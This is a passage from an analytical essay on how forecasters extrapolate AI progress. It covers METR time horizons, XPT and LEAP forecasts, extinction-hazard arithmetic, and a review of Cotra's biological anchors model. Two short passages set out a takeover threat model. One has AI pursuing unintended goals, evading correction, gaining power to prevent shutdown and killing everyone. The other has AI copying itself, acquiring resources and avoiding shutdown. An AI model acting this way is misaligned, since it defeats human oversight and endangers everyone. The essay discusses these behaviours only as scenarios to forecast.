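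The change looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's version of the index has risen by an average of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to full self-improvement in less than a year. That extrapolation assumes that an acceleration measured over about one year will continue. In the studies Armstrong reviewed, forecasts that extrapolated an acceleration usually did worse than those that didn't.

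### The limits of the measure

In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but extrapolation magnifies it. Suppose the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and didn't change that of GPT-4o, released 18 months earlier. The forecast's starting value would drop to 256 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen from about 89 days to 93. The forecast for November 2028 would fall from 28,000 hours to about 14,500.

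Long tasks are a more serious problem. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Cotra reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Even the slowest trend, the one since 2019, passes 16 hours in October 2026, so the suite could test less than one year of a three-year forecast.

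*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that METR released in November, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update therefore supports the trend for work that a program can check, but gives much less reason to extend it to other work.

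Internal OpenAI data suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

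That is far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6, but it implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks and because researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. An 80% horizon calculated in the same way rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though both values lie well outside the range of the data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict.

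### World output

World output is easier to measure, but forecasts of it still depend heavily on which assumption is used. As a simplified example, suppose output is growing by 3% a year, with 1 percentage point coming from better technology and 2 from everything else, such as more workers and machines.

For regime persistence, the example uses the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the estimate for the US economy that Roodman cites. It assumes that automated researchers suddenly multiply research effort by ten, and that effort then resumes its earlier growth. The table shows output as a multiple of its present level.

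| Assumption | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant growth | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Same research process, ten times the effort | 2.0 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

With automated researchers, output grows by about 11% in the first year. Growth then falls to about 5% after ten years and slowly returns to 3%, because each advance makes the next one harder. In the long run, output is only about 2.1 times as high as it would have been without automated researchers.

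The XPT defined *transformative AI* by a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. In this example, research effort would have to increase more than fourteenfold to reach that threshold, so a tenfold increase wouldn't be enough.

The forecast changes to explosive growth if better technology keeps adding researchers. Suppose that after the tenfold jump, research effort rises in proportion to A^4.1, where A is the level of technology. The growth rate of technology then rises in proportion to A. Output grows by more than 15% in the third year, and technology in the model becomes infinite after about ten years. So forecasters who expect automated researchers and a stable research process can still disagree about whether growth will be slightly faster for a while or explosive.

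These figures leave out AI that does work other than research, which would raise output directly. They also include no delay between a discovery and its effect on output, although companies may need years to build factories or change how they work.

### Human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster can extrapolate something else, such as AI capability, but then has to explain how it affects the chance of extinction.

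Assuming that the yearly chance of human extinction stays fixed gives a low estimate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 100,000, our species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the yearly chance has probably been lower. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance of extinction by 2100 is less than 0.1%.

Humanity's survival record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out. Almost all of it also comes from before modern technology. Using it to estimate extinction risk in a world with advanced AI assumes that AI adds nothing to that risk, which people dispute.

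A high estimate needs a causal argument that leads from capability to loss of control. One version has five steps:

- Developers build AI that is more capable than people at most important tasks.
- Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers didn't intend.
- People fail to notice or correct this in time.
- The systems gain enough power to prevent people from shutting them down.
- They use that power in a way that kills everyone.

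If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 59% chance. That falls to 33% if each step has an 80% chance, and to 3% if each has a 50% chance. Two people could accept the same argument and the same trend in capability, yet give estimates that differ by a factor of almost 20. METR's horizon is mainly evidence about the first step. The calculation can also underestimate the chance of extinction, because it ignores other ways AI could cause it.

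A low estimate also needs a causal argument if AI keeps becoming more capable. The argument might be that developers will find and fix dangerous behaviour before it causes serious harm, or that AI will never gain enough control over the physical world to cause such harm. A long history of survival without AI doesn't establish either claim.

Companies and their reviewers already assess the risk from particular models by examining causes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a possibility that a base rate of past catastrophes would not have revealed.

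### When a trend conflicts with a stable economy

A continuing trend in AI may be incompatible with a steady economy. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives a similar example in Tesla, whose 50% yearly growth was incompatible with a US economy that kept roughly its present shape. Spending on AI is an extreme case. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. If that monthly growth continued, in a little over three years one researcher's daily use would cost more than the whole world produces in a day.

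It would be a mistake to extend one month's growth that far, but a slower trend leads to the same conflict later. If spending on AI computing started at 1% of world output and doubled every year while output grew by 3% a year, spending would equal all of world output in about seven years.

Long before then, spending would have to slow or the economy would have to grow much faster. If spending slowed, the horizon would also grow more slowly under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. It could keep its pace only if algorithms improved enough to make up for the missing compute, which their model doesn't allow.

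Rapid progress in AI could also make steady economic growth hard to explain. If the trend since 2024 continues, by November 2028 AI will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 14 years. If the economy were still growing by 3% a year then, the reason might be that AI was good only at work that is easy to check, cost too much to run, or spread slowly through companies. OpenAI's results give some evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, since its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. But past economic growth alone doesn't show that any of these obstacles will last.

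Steinhardt trusted the growth forecast for Covid, but for Tesla he trusted the assumption that the economy would stay stable. One difference is the direction of cause and effect. Rising infections disrupted daily life, whereas the size of the economy limits how much one carmaker can sell. With AI, the effects go both ways, because the economy funds computing power and more capable AI could make the economy larger.

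The outcome may therefore depend on whether AI changes the economy before spending reaches its limit. In the example, spending takes seven years to reach that limit, and over those years the trend since 2019 would raise the horizon from 320 minutes to about 22 working years. If METR's tasks are representative of economically useful work, AI should change the economy well before then. If they aren't, the cost of computing power could slow AI progress while the rest of the economy continues much as before.

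## What tournament forecasters assume

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts studied AI, while others studied nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. Participants forecast causes of AI progress, such as spending on computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and its possible effects, such as explosive economic growth and human extinction. Their answers help to show whether people who expect AI to keep improving also expect it to change the world.

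### How the tournament worked

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants worked with teammates to refine their forecasts and reasons. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of "advanced AI" shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%, although only nine experts answered.

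For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes for questions that nobody can check soon. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. Their score depended on how accurate those predictions were. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 20%, but knew that most superforecasters would put it below 1%, could report both honestly and still score well. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons.

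This method rewards people for understanding how others think, but not for being right about 2100. If most participants assume that the world changes slowly, a forecaster can score well by predicting that they will make that assumption. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. But on real events, the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

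### The reasons forecasters gave

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. Hadshar quotes many of these summaries in a post that compares XPT forecasts with a model by Epoch AI. Between them, the teams assumed fixed levels, continuing trends and stable causes.

One question was how much the computing power for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A team explained that its lower forecasts, including its median, started from the cost of present projects "with a modest multiplier", which is close to level persistence. Its higher forecasts assumed trend persistence with a ceiling, with fast growth continuing until it reached a limit such as the budgets of technology companies or the share of GDP that countries have spent on past megaprojects.

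Some forecasters thought that training costs had already stopped growing. One team noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same to train, so the cost seemed to be staying at around $10 million. Another calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, an experiment in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. A line through the few recent costs these forecasters chose would have been almost flat, so assuming a fixed level and assuming a continuing trend gave them the same answer. They weren't rejecting extrapolation, but their forecast depended on how much history they included.

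Other teams made regime forecasts, arguing from causes. Some argued for lower figures because technology companies were cutting costs, developers were running short of text to train on, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would make each experiment less expensive. Others argued for higher figures because they expected AI to earn money, and rich companies and rival governments to compete for it. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, below Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

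A second question was how much more efficient algorithms would become, measured by the computing power an AI system needs to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By May 2019 researchers had cut that amount 44-fold, halving it about every 16 months. Most members of one team assumed that this pace would continue. Another team calculated that the same pace would give a 382-fold improvement by the end of 2024 and a 9,768-fold one by 2030. That calculation included only four years of progress up to the end of 2024. Counting from May 2019 would have made both figures about 2.5 times as large.

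Elsewhere, forecasters doubted that such fast progress could last. One team thought a 44-fold gain would be hard to sustain and wrote that "such levels usually revert to the mean", although it added that the technology was still young. This argument relies on a base rate for growth, which depends on which technologies one averages. The efficiency of image recognition had been improving by about 0.54 a year on a logarithmic scale, much faster than most of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, but close to the 0.50 for transistors, whose costs kept falling for decades.

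The forecasters with the lowest forecasts assumed that nobody would do any more work on the problem. Another team pointed out that nobody had been submitting new results to OpenAI's public record of efficiency gains. If that continued, the official figure could stay at 44 even while algorithms improved. A forecaster could therefore expect a fixed level without expecting AI research to slow down. One team concluded that "stagnation may be just as plausible as further exponential growth".

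Forecasts of the price of computing power show that the starting value can matter as much as the assumption. In one team, five of the eight forecasters relied on obsolete data, many of them from an outdated Wikipedia article. Most predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Hadshar reports a similar comparison with an older model. According to the team's summary, forecasts for 2024 should have been simple "extrapolations of the status quo". This could mean that the price would stay the same or that it would keep falling at the usual rate.

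Teams also disagreed about which record to use when discussing the arrival of advanced AI. One team said its main disagreement came from whether to rely on recent trends or on "the long view", meaning about 75 years of AI research and many failed predictions of success. This record is a good reason to distrust optimistic predictions, but it measures the accuracy of forecasters rather than the speed of AI progress. Another team argued that nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve when growth will slow.

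The summaries are good evidence that some forecasters made each assumption, but not of how many did, because a team could include in its summary an argument that had persuaded only one member.

### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of the economy

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* model estimates when developers could train transformative AI. It uses scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with computing power, to estimate how much computing power they would need. It combines that estimate with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI's default inputs extend past trends. Hadshar replaced the defaults for spending and algorithms with the XPT's numerical forecasts and left the rest of the model unchanged.

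| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
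| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch AI's costs are for 2023, and the others are for 2024. The ranges aren't directly comparable either, because Epoch AI's are 80% confidence intervals, while the XPT ranges use the medians of participants' low and high forecasts.

Growth in spending affects the result most, closely followed by improvement in algorithms. On the image-recognition measure, algorithms had become about 1.7 times as efficient each year, which is slightly above even the top of the range that superforecasters gave. In effect, the superforecasters predicted a damped trend for algorithms and an even slower one for spending.

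They had good reason to expect spending to slow eventually. If the cost of the largest training run grew by 91% a year from $60 million in 2023, by 2050 it would be more than ten times the world's current annual output. Growth of 34% would bring it to about $160 billion, while growth of 11% from $35 million in 2024 would bring it to about $530 million. But knowing that a trend can't last doesn't show when growth will slow or by how much, and neither do the hard limits Steinhardt calculated.

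The superforecasters' direct forecasts of transformative AI were far lower than their inputs imply. Their inputs give a 53% chance by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament their median answer was 3.75%. The experts' inputs give 65%, and their median answer was 16%.

The same gap appears with Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* model, which estimates the computing power needed from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Hadshar reports that, with superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The two models differ by 18 percentage points for 2070, but both give at least nine times the probability that superforecasters stated.

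One explanation is that superforecasters didn't trust the models. They had never endorsed them, and Hadshar warns against treating the models' results as the superforecasters' overall views. A forecaster who otherwise saw no chance of transformative AI by 2070 would have to give the Direct Approach a weight of about 7% to end up at 3.75%. The same calculation for experts gives a weight of about 25%. A weight of 7% is low, but it isn't absurd for someone who doubts that more computing power is enough, as some XPT forecasters did.

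Another explanation is that the models and the survey define transformative AI differently. The Direct Approach estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task, while the survey used the 115% threshold for world output. AI could meet the first definition long before the second. Hadshar's forecasts for three different outcomes show how much the choice of definition matters.

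| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests of ability | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output exceeds 115% of its previous peak | 3.75% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The four tests in the first row include learning a difficult Atari game and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. The second row is the survey's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some decline from one row to the next makes sense, because an AI could pass the tests without being able to do every job, but the decline is steep. Superforecasters thought that impressive AI would probably arrive within a few decades, but that economic growth would almost certainly stay below 15% a year.

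Superforecasters expected AI's inputs to keep growing, but more slowly than before, and the economy to grow at close to its usual rate. For the economy, this assumes a roughly fixed level for the growth rate and therefore a continuing trend for output.

Some of the gap also comes from inconsistent answers. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3% that yearly growth would exceed 15% by 2100, but 3.75% that it would do so by 2070. The medians were 10% and 16% for experts as a whole, and 5% and 15% for AI experts. If growth exceeds 15% by 2070, it has also done so by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too.

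The wording may have contributed to this. The question about 2070 called the event "transformative AI", while the one about 2100 mentioned only GDP. The first might have made people think of recent AI progress, and the second might have reminded them of a long record of steady growth. If so, their assumption depended partly on whether the question mentioned AI or only GDP.

Careless answers to the survey can't explain the low growth forecasts. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no teamwork, so people may have answered it less carefully. But the tournament had both rewards and teamwork, and its superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.75% to growth above 15% by 2100.

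Distrust of the models probably explains part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters' own forecasts were so much higher for AI's abilities than for its economic effects. An expectation of stable growth explains this better. The forecasts don't show where that expectation came from. It could have come from a habit of treating the recent past as normal, or from a considered judgement that regulation, physical work and slow adoption would limit what AI could do.

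### The yearly risk of extinction

Forecasts of extinction for several dates can show whether forecasters assumed a constant hazard. If the chance of extinction is P by one date and Q by another date k years later, the average yearly hazard between them is:

1 − ((1 − Q)/(1 − P))^(1/k)

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median chance that AI would cause human extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Extinction here means a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The AI experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The table shows these as yearly hazards, counting from 2022.

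| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' hazard divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.0000125% | 0.0025% | 200 |
| 2030–2050 | 0.0015% | 0.054% | 36 |
| 2050–2100 | 0.0070% | 0.039% | 5.5 |

The superforecasters' hazard rises about 120-fold after 2030 and almost fivefold again after 2050. If they had assumed a constant hazard and still reached 0.38% by 2100, their forecast for 2030 would have been about 0.04%, roughly 390 times what they gave. They expected the world to become more dangerous, so their low estimates can't come from projecting the present risk forward.

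The experts' hazard also rises after 2030, but it falls by more than a quarter after 2050. A constant hazard of 0.039% a year from 2022 would give their median forecasts of 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, but their forecast for 2030 is much lower than that rate would give. One possible reason for the later fall is that if people survive the first decades of advanced AI, they will probably have learned how to control it.

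These hazards are approximate because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another. Suppose three people give extinction risks of 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.3% by 2050, and 0.02%, 1% and 0.38% respectively by 2100. Subtracting the median for 2050 (0.03%) from the median for 2100 (0.38%) gives 0.35 percentage points of risk between those dates. But the individual increases are 0.01, 0.97 and 0.08 points, so the median increase is 0.08 points.

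People also find it hard to put numbers on very unlikely events. Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that nobody knows how to elicit such forecasts well. The superforecasters' 0.0001% for 2030 is one in a million, which may have been a convenient way to write "almost impossible". But a higher figure for 2030 would leave less of the 0.03% for the following 20 years, making the rise after 2050 steeper by comparison.

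The superforecasters' expectation of slow AI progress explains only part of their low estimates of extinction risk. In the survey after the tournament, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at just 1% even if AGI arrived by 2070. In the tournament, the same respondents had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. Assuming AGI therefore raised their estimate a little more than fourfold, though the comparison is loose because the survey question covered extinction from any cause.

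### How the Good Judgment Project trained forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, taught its participants rules that can lead to different assumptions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two courses of about 45 minutes, which the project assigned at random in the first year. *Probability training* told people to consider reference classes, average estimates from several sources, and extrapolate over time for questions about continuous variables. *Scenario training* encouraged people to imagine more possible futures but warned them against predicting too much change.

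Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. In the middle two weeks that a question was open, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.36 after probability training, compared with 0.40 for those without any. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier. Mellers and colleagues kept probability training for the second year and dropped the other course.

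The experiment tested each course as a whole, so it can't show whether the advice to extrapolate helped. Most questions were about whether something would happen, and they stayed open for an average of 102 days, which is usually too short for a fixed level and a continuing trend to differ much. So although participants learned about both base rates and trends, they had little practice choosing between them.

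The training can't fully explain how superforecasters think either. Mellers and colleagues formed the first elite teams from the five best performers in each of 12 experimental groups, some of which had received no training.

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all given forecasts in the XPT that put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI-safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

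The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31, but the two groups' forecasts hardly moved towards each other. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

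The sceptics expected AI to keep improving. They gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. One sceptic said they had forecast the price of computing power from "crude estimates of current trends".

These figures suggest that the groups disagreed less about the speed of AI progress than about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it. Dividing each group's risk of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. These ratios are rough, because they divide one median by another and because AI that arrived in 2095 would have little time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But the groups' expected dates would have to differ enormously to explain such a large gap.

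According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans, for example, drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

Both groups therefore relied on the past but used different reference classes. The sceptics' class contains many more cases, since most decades pass without a transformation, but hardly any of those cases involved a technology as capable as people. The concerned group's class includes a large difference in intelligence, but mammoths had no influence over what humans turned out to be like, whereas people design and test AI systems.

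The sceptics were also more doubtful about arguments with several theoretical steps. This caution is reasonable, but a forecaster who rejects such an argument still relies on a default assumption, and the two groups had different defaults.

Real demonstrations would change the sceptics' minds more than theory would. If METR or a similar organisation found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at 1%, compared with 25% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the typical sceptic and concerned participant.

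The groups' forecasts were closer for the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI, including extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned group. However, the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

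The sceptics could therefore accept that AI would keep improving without expecting it to end human control for centuries. Their XPT forecasts of AI capability and economic growth followed a similar pattern.

### Forecasts of the time horizon in 2026

More recent surveys ask about METR's time horizon directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

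The table compares these forecasts with level persistence and METR's past trends. METR calculated those trends from the 50% horizon, and the table applies them to the 80% horizon on the assumption that both grow equally fast.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | None |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
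| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 6.5 months |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 4.3 months |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 11 hours | 2.9 months |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to METR's trend since 2019, so they didn't assume a fixed level, but their forecasts were well below the faster trends since 2023 and 2024. The doubling times are counted from the day the survey opened. Counting from the record-holding model's earlier release would make the implied growth a little slower.

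On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'. For the experts' forecast to be exactly right, growth for the rest of the year would have to slow to a rate at which the horizon takes almost five years to double. But the record rises in jumps when companies release new models, so one large jump doesn't prove that the underlying trend has sped up.

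The panel expected growth to slow after 2026. Experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 instead implies a doubling time of between two and a half and just over three years. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months. Both groups seem to have used a damped trend, with much stronger damping among the experts. As with the extinction forecasts, the median answers to two questions may not describe any one person's view.

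These superforecasters were less conservative than the experts, whereas superforecasters in the XPT had usually been more conservative. They also expected AGI much sooner than the XPT group had. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happened. This implies a chance of about 40% by 2047 (half of 80%), compared with 13% by 2070 in the survey after the XPT. Part of the increase comes from the new definition of AGI, which is easier to meet because it covers only non-physical work.

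Changes in definition can't explain another increase. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked panellists to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise upwards about as much as they revise downwards over time. A single upward revision could be due to chance or surprising news, but a long series would suggest that the panel keeps underestimating how fast AI is changing.

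## What AI-risk analysts and their critics assume

Analysts who worry about AI have often built explicit models, while their critics tend to argue from the history of technology or the cost of computing power. Both sides expect parts of the present to last, and they mostly disagree about which parts. It is therefore too simple to say, as people sometimes do, that sceptics assume the status quo and worried analysts reject it.

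### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, forecasts when developers could train a *transformative model*. This is an AI model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then forecast when a developer could afford it.

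Nobody had trained a generally intelligent model, so no trend could show how much computing power one would need. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation behind it in six ways.

| Anchor | What it counts | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
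| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model, which is different from METR's time horizon. The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

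To forecast when developers could afford the training, she extended three trends and gave each a ceiling:

- *Price.* The price of computing power halves every 2.5 years and stops falling after a millionfold drop, which would take about 50 years.
- *Spending.* The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
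- *Algorithms.* Better algorithms halve the computing power needed every two to three years for most anchors. The total improvement can't exceed a factor of between 100 and 100,000, depending on the anchor.

The ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress greatly slow the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its limit in about 2042, and its growth then drops from 41% a year to 3%. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms can improve by a factor of 1,000 at most, which takes until about 2040. Effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year until then, but only 36% a year once both limits are reached.

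Cotra assumed that trends would continue for about 20 years and then slow sharply. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra thought the early figures were too high, because of obstacles such as regulation, and the later ones too low, because researchers would probably find other routes.

In 2022, she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. These figures imply a yearly hazard of about 6% in the late 2030s but only 2% in the 2040s. A falling hazard makes sense if AI progress depends on spending that can't keep growing so fast.

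Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the model's estimates as "very much in flux". In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on plausible dates.

### What the model got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. It draws on John Crox's review of a later version of the model, to which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate is about 200%, or a threefold improvement.

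The model therefore projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of that gap. The rest comes mainly from longer training runs, which the model left out, and smaller errors in the same direction.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. By a simplified calculation, effective compute would have to grow about 300-billion-fold from that level to reach the medium-horizon anchor.

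| Growth in effective compute | Year the anchor is reached |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as forecast | 2041 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithms corrected | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold, the later estimate | 2031 |

Cotra's full model gives later dates than the first row because it assumes slower growth after 2025 and includes more demanding anchors. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, that version predicted AGI in 2030.

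Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have been almost enough on its own to fix the forecast, but this is true only if Cotra's ceiling on that progress is also removed. At a threefold gain each year, algorithmic progress would reach the thousandfold limit by 2026. After that, only more computing power could close the gap, and the simplified forecast would move only from 2041 to 2039. The assumed end of the trend therefore mattered as much as its assumed speed.

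Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition record that XPT forecasters also used, which showed a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative models, partly because researchers had been working directly on the image-recognition benchmark but could not yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model.

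According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious gains. Image recognition was an easy task by then. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of Cotra's error came from using the image-recognition record and 30% from assuming slower progress than that record showed. She had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithms, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the forecast was based on one paper.

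The model's forecast was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range that included faster progress would have given more weight to early dates.

### Extending one trend

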